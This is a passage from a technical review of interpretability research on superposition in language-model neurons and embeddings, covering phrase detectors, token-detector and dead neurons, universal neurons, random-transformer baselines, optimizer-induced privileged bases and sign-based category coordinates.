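The summed activation of several neurons can single out one word pair even when each neuron responds to many, because the neurons mostly respond to different other pairs. Suppose a model processes a million different word pairs, and each of three neurons fires on a random 1% of them. Each neuron then responds to 10,000 pairs, but any two share only about 100, and only about one pair excites all three by chance. If "social security" excites each neuron at strength 4, its total is 12, while nearly all other pairs that excite the neurons at the same strength reach 4 or 8. A threshold of 10 therefore leaves about one false alarm instead of 10,000. Even a pair that excites a single neuron at strength 9 stays below the threshold.

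The method works best if only one pair can be present at a time. Otherwise, one phrase could excite the first two neurons while another excited the third, and the total would also be 12. Word pairs meet this condition because only one can end at each token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect phrases to be unusually well suited to superposition. This fits the toy models, which readily superposed features that never occurred together. The condition is less likely to hold for other properties of the text, such as its language or subject, which are present at the same token as the word pair and may also affect the three neurons.

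This is good evidence against the alignment claim for phrases in these layers, but weaker evidence that training organised the neurons into groups. With 92 billion possible trios, some would probably isolate a given phrase by chance. As with the random networks of Hänni and colleagues, a feature can also be readable from a combination of neurons even if training did not create that combination and no later layer uses it. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons usually identify the phrases better than random directions in the same layer, which suggests that the neuron axes matter.

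### Turning tokens into words and phrases

These neurons fit an account of early layers called detokenization. "Softmax Linear Units" (2022) proposed that early neurons combine neighbouring tokens into units that later layers can use. Tokens do not always match words or concepts. "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but without the space it splits into "Har" and "vard". "Social security" is always two tokens, although it names one thing.

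This account gives a reason for superposition, because there are far more useful phrases than neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while Pythia 1B has 131,072 neurons. Most pairs are meaningless, but the useful ones include names, technical terms and fragments of split words. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that it probably stores information about more people than that. Each name takes at least two tokens, so the model needs some nonlinear step to distinguish people who share a surname. This estimate is plausible, but strictly demonstrating superposition would require a count of features.

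Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that detected particular prefixes and suffixes, although a probe with access to the whole layer detected them fairly well. This is consistent with the account that early neurons assemble features from several tokens. Prefixes and suffixes are properties of a single token, so the token embedding can already contain them and early neurons would not need to assemble them.

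Besides joining tokens, detokenizing neurons may also add related information. For example, a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" could write "this is in Paris" into the residual stream in the same step. The feature we assign to such a neuron then depends partly on whether we describe it by its input or its output.

### Large weights and negative biases

For a more general sign of superposition, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the neurons' weights, guided by a small construction. Suppose $n$ features, of which exactly one is present at a time, share two dimensions. Their directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and a ReLU neuron for each feature reads along that feature's direction. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives $\alpha^2$ and the two neighbouring neurons receive $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$. The bias has to cancel the neighbours' input exactly, and the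 correct neuron must still output 1. This requires

$$b = -\alpha^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right), \qquad \alpha^2\left(1-\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\right) = 1$$

Packing features more tightly requires longer read vectors and more negative biases. With five features, the read vectors need a length of 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. With 12 features, these values are 2.7 and −6.5, and with 100 they are 22.5 and −506. When the researchers multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its read vector, the products were more negative in the early layers of all seven models, as predicted. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

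The inference has a gap, which Gurnee and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream rather than neurons that share features. Other causes, such as phrase detection itself, could also produce the same weights. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ fires only when both words are present, and it needs the negative bias even if it detects only one phrase. Early layers full of monosemantic phrase detectors might therefore show some of the same pattern.

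### Context neurons, in the middle and at the start

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that looked much more like dedicated features. These context neurons respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language. They located these neurons by averaging each neuron's activation over the passage, then checked them token by token. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, for example, responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

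Researchers also tested what these neurons do by removing one at a time, fixing its output at zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so the effect of a single neuron shrank roughly in proportion. A large model evidently also represents the context outside any one specialised neuron.

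Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons why context might have its own neurons. Context helps predict nearly every token in a passage, so interference would worsen many predictions. It also has to be inferred from many small clues, so it is harder to separate with a sharp threshold than a phrase is. They don't claim that the neurons are monosemantic, because the French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments.

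The contrast between shared early neurons and dedicated middle ones is less clear in GPT-2. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding topic or style. Attention runs before the MLP in each GPT-2 layer, so even first-layer neurons can receive information from earlier tokens.

Gibson used the model's weights, rather than activations collected over a large body of text, to find neurons that respond to the preceding text. Six attention heads in the first layer spread their attention widely over that text. An attention head divides each token's score by the total for all tokens, and for these six heads the total stays fairly stable from text to text, so Gibson measured it on one sample text and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron is then approximately a weighted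 sum over the preceding tokens, with each token's contribution fixed by the weights. For neuron 704, "favour", "whilst" and "BBC" raise the activation, while "favor", "gotten" and "Texas" lower it. Gibson could therefore tell that the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, even though it never fired on the sample text.

Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation's median correlation with the heads' true contribution was 0.95. Gibson's method selected at least 100 neurons, most of which matched a recognisable topic, such as astronomy, religion or elections.

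The listed neurons don't match features one-to-one. At least five of them respond to programming, with heavily overlapping vocabularies. The most influential words for neuron 254 include "suspect", "football", "concert" and "knife", which could reflect local news or several unrelated topics. Gibson had another language model label each neuron from its top 50 tokens and told it to leave out neurons dominated by odd fragments, so the published list is cleaner than the full set. The analysis fixes the current token as "the" and covers only what the six heads contribute. A neuron that detects British spelling through those heads may still respond to something else through the current token.

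### Neurons for a single word, and neurons that never fire

Some early neurons behave nearly as the alignment claim predicts. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron's output is either exactly zero or positive, and they could count every activation rather than examine only the strongest.

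Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared, whatever came before it. The largest model they studied had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The detectors in each layer responded to no more than about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together responded to more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below had not. They also found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

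These neurons fit the alignment claim about as well as any known in a language model, but they are rare. OPT-66B has about 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864), and roughly 0.2% of them are token detectors. Their outputs are also more complicated than their inputs. More than 80% of the detectors write a vector that points away from the token they detect, and they often promote likely next words. For example, the neuron for "weather" helps remove "weather" from the residual stream and makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely.

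Voita and colleagues also found many dead neurons, which never fired while the models processed more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. Dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

This fits poorly with the view that early layers have far more features than neurons, because a layer short of neurons should not leave most of them unused. Voita and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite of Gurnee and colleagues. They argue that early layers handle a limited number of shallow patterns, such as individual words, so a large model can give many of these patterns their own neurons. Higher layers, they argue, handle a much larger range of meanings and have to spread them across neurons.

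The two studies may partly describe different features. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and a few thousand detectors can cover a good share of them, but there are far more phrases. Some of the silent neurons may also respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens of text, as Voita and colleagues note. Others may have stopped firing during training and never recovered, since a ReLU neuron that never fires receives no gradient. If so, the layer could have unused neurons and still mix features in the others, much as the small networks on LessWrong did when they had room to separate them. Neither study counts the features in a layer, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

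Architecture also matters. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and its neurons were much less selective for particular tokens. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises the residual stream after each block instead of before. GPT-2 XL normalises before each block, but its GELU neurons almost never output exactly zero, so counting dead neurons the same way would not work.

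Another group of OPT neurons responds to a token's position rather than its content. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each fire within certain ranges of positions and together cover the full 2,048-token window. Their behaviour barely changes between encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. The words on which such a neuron fires would look like a meaningless assortment, so someone reading a list of them might call the neuron polysemantic even though it responds to one clear feature.

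### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same neurons appear in GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points, which we would not expect if each neuron's mixture of features were an accident of training. The study compared the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs, and these universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

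The recurring neurons are evidence for a privileged basis, because models that placed features at arbitrary angles to the neuron axes would rarely reproduce the same neuron. The other 95% or more don't recur, which is harder to interpret. Superposition would spread features across neurons differently in each model, but monosemantic neurons might also fail to match if one model had a single neuron for programming and another had separate neurons for Java and Python.

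*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 follow-up, tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions noticeably worse. Those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the models' output, which suggests that they carry important basic information. Part of this effect may come from their position, since every later layer builds on the first layer's output.

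### An attempt to follow a lookup neuron by neuron

If early neurons combine tokens into names, researchers should be able to trace how a name leads to a fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried this for athletes in Pythia 2.8B. The model had to recall whether a person with a two-token name, such as Michael Jordan, played baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup down to the five MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6, which together identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

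Under the simplest hypothesis, each neuron combines first names and surnames directly and outputs all the model's stored facts about the athletes it detects. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute something like "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)". It would also fire on Tim Jordan, but several neurons with different sets of athletes could cancel such errors, as in the "social security" sum.

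The team tested this hypothesis in several ways, and it failed. Cutting the connections between the five blocks made the predictions significantly worse, but it should have done little harm if every neuron worked directly from the tokens. The same neurons should also have mattered for every fact about an athlete, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were almost unrelated to those that mattered for another, except for two facts that were both years.

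The remaining test measured how far a neuron's activation $a$ behaves like a logical AND of first name $F$ and surname $L$:

$$E[a \mid F, L] - E[a \mid \lnot F, L] - E[a \mid F, \lnot L] + E[a \mid \lnot F, \lnot L]$$

This measure is 1 for a perfect AND, 0 for a neuron that only adds the two signals, and −1 for an OR. The team calculated how much of the total arises at each neuron's own GELU and goes directly to the attention head that extracts the sport. For the median athlete, this was only about 23%, so most of the combining involved intermediate steps across layers. The team warn that this measurement required many subjective choices.

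They had partial success with a second hypothesis, that the first blocks scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later blocks look the code up. Most blocks broke the additive structure of the names. But information about the sport increased gradually from layer to layer, without the sharp switch that a pure version of the hypothesis predicts. The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

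Neuron 6045 in layer 5 still stood out, because its activation was higher for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Outside the list of athletes, it responded to baseball in news articles, but on Wikipedia it also fired on the word "External" in "External links". The team didn't investigate this in detail, but they think the neuron is probably not monosemantic.

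These results indicate that detokenization is less of a neuron-by-neuron process than the phrase experiments suggest. Early layers turn strings of tokens into useful units, but this can happen over several layers, and an individual neuron may contribute only a fragment that has no meaning on its own.

### What the strongest activations hide

Many descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them most. This hides weaker responses, as it would in the absolute-value networks. If a neuron fires at strength 10 on one phrase and at strength 6 on a hundred equally common others, its top 20 examples will all be of the first phrase, even though 99% of its activations come from the others.

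The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can vary with the text sampled. Gurnee and colleagues examined the neuron that responds to "prime factors" on 300 million tokens and found that a wide range of phrases activated it. On a different sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those 20 examples might have labelled it a neuron for German words about beauty. Gurnee and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, a term from a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT.

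Looking at the whole distribution can also mislead if the feature is rare. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 when Gurnee and colleagues compared titles with a sample of other tokens. But ordinary text contains far more tokens outside titles than inside them, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false positives. Over all text, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, so the neuron's feature was broader than paper titles but still coherent.

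Averaging a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary shows more fully what the neuron responds to. These averages showed that several neurons that had seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete responded to anything connected with the sport, and that the "ice hockey" neuron responded to Canada. The studies of GPT-2 XL by Pichat and colleagues use similar averages but keep only the 100 tokens with the highest averages for each neuron, so they can still miss a weaker second meaning.

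The strict test that Voita and colleagues used avoids the problem by counting every activation equally, but its results depend on the sample, which was about 5 million tokens. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens would probably not have appeared, and a neuron that responded to a thousand such phrases could still have passed as a detector for a single word.

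## The geometry of token embeddings and of the residual stream

In GPT-2, a neuron in layer 0 receives the token's embedding, a position vector, and the output of the first attention heads. The embeddings therefore limit which tokens the neuron can distinguish. If two tokens have nearly the same embedding, a neuron that responds strongly to one will usually respond to the other. Most of the measurements below come from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, compared with 1,600 in GPT-2 XL.

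### A component that all tokens share

Real token embeddings lean towards one side of the space, a property called anisotropy, so two unrelated tokens can have a clearly positive cosine similarity. The calculations for random vectors assumed that embeddings point in all directions equally.

Adding (0, 0, 1) to the orthogonal vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These have a dot product of 1 and lengths of $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is 0.5. The difference between the two vectors is still (1, −1, 0). In general, adding the same perpendicular vector of length $s$ to two orthogonal unit vectors gives a cosine of $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.2 for $s = 0.5$ and 0.8 for $s = 2$.

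The same effect can be measured across a whole vocabulary. If we scale all $N$ embeddings to length 1 and write them as $u_1, \dots, u_N$, then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i \cdot u_j \;=\; \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2$$

The left side is the average cosine over all pairs, so this average is positive whenever the mean of the scaled vectors isn't zero. (The average includes each token paired with itself, but with 50,257 tokens those pairs hardly affect it.)

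In GPT-2 Small, the mean token embedding is much longer than it would be if the embeddings were scattered around zero. It points almost exactly along the strongest direction in the embedding table, and all the embeddings have components of the same sign along that direction. The next two directions separate tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't. The raw cosine similarity between two token embeddings therefore partly reflects this shared component and whether both tokens begin with a space.

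Subtracting the mean embedding from every token removes the shared component and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. The mean should come from the whole vocabulary, because subtracting the mean of a small group can distort the angles within it. If $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length have their own mean subtracted, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. This is negligible for 50,257 vectors, but it is −0.11 for ten and −1 for two. PCA on a small group of tokens has the same problem, since it normally subtracts the mean of the selected vectors.

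The shared component need not stop a neuron from distinguishing tokens. If an embedding is $m + t$, where $m$ is the shared part and $t$ is specific to the token, a neuron with read vector $w$ receives $w \cdot m + w \cdot t$. The first term is the same for every token, so the neuron's bias can cancel it. The cancellation isn't exact in GPT-2 because the model first rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the token.

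Anisotropy also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. The typical cosine between random directions falls with width, from 0.036 in 768 dimensions to 0.025 in 1,600. But if the shared component makes up a fifth of each embedding's squared length, the average cosine between tokens is about 0.2 at any width, and comparing raw cosines across sizes would mostly compare shared components.

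A more direct test of whether tokens are distinguishable is to take the dot product of each embedding with every embedding in the table. For almost every token in GPT-2 Small, the largest product is with itself. The exceptions are pairs of nearly parallel embeddings with different lengths, such as some words with and without a leading space. Some other tokens, mostly fragments of web page code, cluster in one small region. They may have appeared rarely in the training data, in which case training would have done little to separate them.

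### Tokens and positions

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token embedding before layer 0. This could make the two hard to separate, but GPT-2 Small largely avoids the problem. About 30 directions capture nearly all the variation among its 1,024 position vectors, and most of these are directions in which token embeddings vary least. Layer 0 neurons respond strongly to the main token directions and only weakly to the position directions.

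This is close to orthogonality between two families of features, and it fits the toy-model results. Every input has both a token and a position, so their features always occur together. Small networks with enough dimensions represented such features in orthogonal directions.

The shared component is a partial exception. The position vectors are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 coordinates. In many of these, token embeddings have unusually large averages but vary little, so the shared component should not hide the position.

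Positional information also survives the first layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) averaged GPT-2's residual stream over many texts, which removes most differences in content, and then applied PCA. The helix that the position vectors trace was still visible in blocks 2 to 8.

### Read vectors as sums of token embeddings

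*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) tests whether GPT-2 Small uses token embeddings as nearly orthogonal building blocks. A vector symbolic architecture assigns each concept a nearly orthogonal vector and represents a set of concepts by adding their vectors. The dot product of a concept's vector with the sum shows whether the concept is in the set. A neuron whose read vector is the sum of several token embeddings would respond to any of those tokens.

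They first multiplied several of the model's weight matrices by their own transposes, which puts each vector's squared length on the diagonal and the dot products between different vectors everywhere else. The token embeddings, the attention matrices and the MLP write vectors all had strong diagonals. This is weak evidence that training separated the vectors, since random vectors would give the same picture. They also reported no cosine statistics, and a modest positive cosine between all tokens would be easy to miss next to a bright diagonal. They noted that related tokens, such as variants of "the", have high dot products.

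Knittel and colleagues also report that the mean of the embeddings is near zero, below 0.05. This need not conflict with a large shared component. They are concerned with GPT-2's normalisation step, which subtracts the average of a vector's own 768 entries. Those entries can average zero even if every token has the same large positive value in one coordinate and the same large negative value in another.

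They then tried to rebuild each layer-0 read vector from token embeddings. For each neuron, they started with the tokens whose centred embeddings best matched the read vector and kept adding tokens as long as the cosine between the sum and the read vector improved. They used unweighted sums because a weighted sum of enough tokens could match any vector. More than 80% of the neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.5, and more than 95% reached at least 0.3. These figures include contributions from attention heads.

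These numbers are less impressive than they look. If the token embeddings and the read vector were random, the 40 best matches among 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with the read vector, and their sum would have a cosine of about 0.62. Picking the best from so many candidates is enough to produce a good match. A cosine of 0.5 also accounts for only a quarter of the read vector's squared length.

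The tokens that make up the sums are better evidence. Neuron 186 matched "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". Neuron 1844 matched a list of mostly male first names, with a cosine of 0.69. Each of these neurons may well have one broad feature, even though its read vector combines many tokens. Neuron 12 is harder to judge, because its list includes "CNN", "NBC", "Cold", "lying" and "TRUMP". Neither kind supports the weight claim, because read vectors overlap when neurons share tokens or respond to tokens with similar embeddings.

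Neuron 2537 in layer 1 gives much stronger evidence of a specific connection. Its read vector has a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of the write vectors of just two layer-0 neurons, both with negative signs. Such a close match from two vectors is very unlikely to arise by chance. So this neuron reads almost entirely from those two neurons, and it is most active when they are inactive.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

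Token embeddings can make an untrained network look interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of randomised versions of the same models. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents (directions) as the residual stream had dimensions, and could use 32 of them per token.

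Heap and colleagues took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of what activated each one. In the main test, the language model saw texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. They scored these judgements by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

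| Version of the model | Token embeddings | Other weights | Explanation scores in the largest model | Range of tokens that activate a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Widens with depth |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, at the trained scale | Similar to trained | Narrow |
| Fully re-randomised | Random but fixed for each token | Random, at the trained scale | Similar to trained | Narrow |
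| Before training | Random but fixed for each token | Original starting values | Similar to trained | Narrow |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained | Near chance | Wide |

The scores depend on each word entering the network as the same vector every time. The control removes this consistency but keeps all the trained weights except the embeddings, and its latents are almost impossible to explain. The random networks have learned nothing, but they transform each token consistently. In one of them, a latent in layer 4 fired on "papers" and another in layer 12 fired on "trainers". Such latents are easy to explain, but they are only evidence that the token's identity is preserved through the random weights.

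The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it. In Pythia 1B, they trained deliberately poor autoencoders with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the residual stream much worse, but their latents still received similar explanation scores.

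Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if the latent fires on one token and high if it fires on many. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, where the latents that did respond to many tokens were usually hard to explain. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and could still be explained accurately, such as one in layer 8 that responded to phrases about economic development.

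A short calculation shows why random weights can preserve superposition. If sparse features $z$ produce the vector $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The features and their sparsity are unchanged, and only their directions differ. The nonlinearity complicates this, so Heap and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. With a well-chosen sparsity penalty, an autoencoder could recover the feature directions almost perfectly. It also found a much sparser description of these data than of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance.

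They then passed both the structured data and the pure noise through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. The output from the noise was now almost as easy to describe sparsely as the output from the structured data. Random networks may therefore create some apparent superposition as well as preserve it, so a good sparse reconstruction of an MLP's output is not enough to show that the input contained sparse features.

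To see whether word vectors have this kind of structure, Heap and colleagues applied the same procedure to Pythia's token embeddings and to GloVe vectors, which are older word vectors learned from how often words occur together. The GloVe vectors were easier to describe sparsely than matching Gaussian noise, but the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing the vectors and the noise through a random network again made both easier to describe sparsely. The experiment used one random seed, and it does not show whether the word vectors have fewer sparse features or the autoencoder failed to find some of them.

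Embedding tables pose a further problem for this test because they always have a sparse description. A dictionary with one direction per token reconstructs every embedding perfectly with a single active latent. A sparse description is therefore interesting only if far fewer latents than tokens can reconstruct the embeddings, or if the latents correspond to properties that many tokens share.

Heap and colleagues studied autoencoder latents, but their warning also applies to early neurons, where a label that fits well may describe token identities that any network would pass on. The single-word neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are harder to explain away like this. A ReLU neuron with random weights and no bias would fire on roughly half the vocabulary, so a neuron that fires on only a few tokens must have learned not to fire on the rest.

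### Why some coordinates stand out

Some coordinates of GPT-2 Small's residual stream are clearly unusual, even though the rotation argument implies that they should be arbitrary. These include about 40 that encode position. Coordinate 138 roughly tracks how common a token is, and the normalisation steps before many of the MLP blocks amplify it.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why the stream's coordinates differ from random directions in trained models. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the difference to Adam, the usual optimiser for training transformers.

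Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient. If we rotate the coordinates, the gradient rotates with them and training takes the same path. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so its path depends on the coordinates. For example, if the first gradient is (3, 1), Adam steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates.

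The post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* tested the explanation by training a 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories. Trained with Adam, the model developed the coordinates with unusually large values seen in bigger models. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent produced a residual stream with no privileged basis. The model is tiny, but changing only the optimiser is a good test of the cause.

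The argument from architecture was correct but left out training. Still, a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features align with individual coordinates here, just as it doesn't guarantee that they align with individual neurons, and one coordinate that tracks word frequency is little evidence about the other 767.

### Can the sign of one coordinate identify a category?

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the much stronger claim that a transformer's ordinary coordinates are already good enough for reading features. Each coordinate's sign is supposed to carry content, and its size confidence. Nalagatla tested this on four language models, the smallest of which use 2,560 coordinates, and on three vision and audio models.

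The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records the sign of every coordinate at a chosen layer. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or currencies, Nalagatla picked 50 example tokens. If a coordinate is positive for a share $p_{\text{in}}$ of the examples and $p_{\text{out}}$ of all other tokens, then the AUC of its sign is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + |p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}|}{2}$$

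In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of 0.80. Nalagatla then took all the coordinates that reached 0.75 and scored each token by the share of them that had the expected sign, which raised the AUC to 0.98. In three models tested on running text instead of isolated tokens, the AUC of this combined score was lower, at 0.72 to 0.86.

Several controls show that the categories did not arise by chance from searching thousands of coordinates. With 100 sets of randomly chosen tokens, the best coordinate almost never scored above 0.64 in Qwen or 0.69 in Mistral 7B, and every real category scored above its model's threshold. In models with random weights, the average fell to between 0.60 and 0.68. The result therefore depends on training, which partly answers the concern Heap and colleagues raised. But random weights remove all learned similarity between tokens,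 so this control shows that the categories are learned but not whether they lie along the coordinates.

A coordinate with an AUC of 0.80 is far from monosemantic. For example, a coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal tokens and 30% of all others has an AUC of exactly 0.80. Qwen's vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens. If 1,000 of them name animals, the coordinate is positive for about 900 animals and 74,000 other tokens, so only about 1% of its positive tokens are animals. A sign also has no value for "absent". It divides the entire vocabulary into two large groups, although a feature such as "animal" should be absent from nearly all tokens.

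Nalagatla's other results point the same way. In an unsupervised search, 1,500 random starting tokens each produced a sign pattern covering about 897 of Qwen's 2,560 coordinates, so the average coordinate belongs to more than 500 patterns. (For this search, Nalagatla first subtracted each coordinate's mean over the vocabulary, because otherwise the coordinates with a strong shared value dominated the comparison.)

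The combined score is itself a direction. If $D$ is the set of chosen coordinates and $\pi_d$ is the expected sign of coordinate $d$, then the share of matching signs is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \pi_d\,\text{sign}(h_d)$$

The sum is the dot product between the token's signs and a vector of +1s and −1s. With 897 coordinates, that vector has an absolute cosine of 0.033 with each coordinate axis, so it isn't close to any of them. Nalagatla points out that the weights of trained linear probes nearly always have the expected signs and calls the probes "axis-aligned". But we would expect the signs to match in any basis, since the sign of each weight tends to match the side of that coordinate the category falls on.

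Nalagatla doesn't report a control that applies the same random rotation to all the vectors. After such a rotation, two vectors at an angle $\theta$ have matching signs in an expected share $1 - \theta/\pi$ of the coordinates. This share is one half for orthogonal vectors and two thirds for vectors 60 degrees apart, a difference that is easy to detect with 2,560 coordinates. Related tokens would therefore share many signs in almost any basis. The ordinary coordinates are special only if their scores drop after the rotation.

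The same objection applies to the finding that signs alone preserve much of a model's prediction. When Nalagatla set every value in the final state to +1 or −1, the correct next token stayed among the top five in 60% to 93% of prompts. In any basis, if a vector's entries follow a normal distribution, replacing them with their signs leaves a cosine of about 0.80 with the original.

Nalagatla also reversed all the signs in a category's pattern while the models were running. This lowered the model's scores for words in that category, typically by 5 to 24 logits (the raw scores that become probabilities). Reversing an equal number of random coordinates, or the non-overlapping part of another category's pattern, had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the whole pattern affects the output. But reversing a single coordinate did nothing, and the effect appeared only after about 200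 to 500 reversals. The intervention also worked only near the end of the network, so it provides no causal evidence about early layers.

Categories can often be read from the embeddings too, though this varies by model. In Gemma 3-4B, 87% of the categories had a coordinate with an AUC of at least 0.75 at the embedding stage, but only 31% did after four layers. In Mistral 7B, the share rose from 56% to 98% between the same two points. The useful coordinates also change from layer to layer, so we could learn little about coordinate 847 in one layer from its label in another.

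A network can be in superposition even when its individual coordinates look almost independent. Nalagatla notes that the sign of one coordinate in these models reveals almost nothing about the sign of another, with an average mutual information of at most about 0.005 bits out of a possible 1. Nalagatla presents this as evidence that the models are not in the kind of superposition that toy models exhibit, but one of the toy networks in the same paper had the same value while storing 22 features in 20 dimensions.

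The paper also applies the sign test to MLP neurons. In Qwen, the best single neuron for a category had an average AUC of 0.82, against 0.80 for the best residual coordinate under the same conditions. The gaps in the other three models were also less than 0.05. If neurons were much better aligned with these categories than residual coordinates, we might expect a larger advantage. However, the neurons come from late layers. The test also ignores how strongly they fire, so it could miss neurons that respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest.

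## Principal component analyses of the tokens that excite a neuron

Many early neurons respond to lists of tokens with no obvious common theme. In a series of papers since 2024, Pichat and colleagues have tried to explain such lists for the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. They argue that a layer-1 neuron takes over a separate group of tokens from each of the layer-0 neurons that feed it most strongly. Their claim about the angles between these groups is based mainly on a principal component analysis.

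### Core-tokens

The data come from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for which researchers recorded every neuron's activations on many 64-token stretches of web text. For each neuron, Pichat and colleagues keep the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, which they call core-tokens. They wanted a broader sample than OpenAI, which had described each neuron from the five texts that excited it most.

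Averaging removes most of the influence of context, which Pichat and colleagues accept as a limitation. This loss of context probably affects layer 1 more than layer 0, because layer-1 neurons have more opportunity to combine neighbouring tokens. A neuron that fires on "security" only after "social" will have a low average for "security", which may then not appear among its core-tokens. The recorded activations also contain a small error, because OpenAI ran the models with the wrong version of GELU. The median error in GPT-2 Small was 0.009, according to the dataset's description as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. That would hardly matter here, since core-tokens typically have average activations between 1 and 3.

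In October 2024, Pichat and colleagues sorted each neuron's core-tokens by activation and calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring tokens on the list. The average was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. They consider these values low and conclude that tokens with similar activations need not have similar meanings. For instance, "kinderg" comes between "Library" and "menu" on the list for neuron 163 in layer 1.

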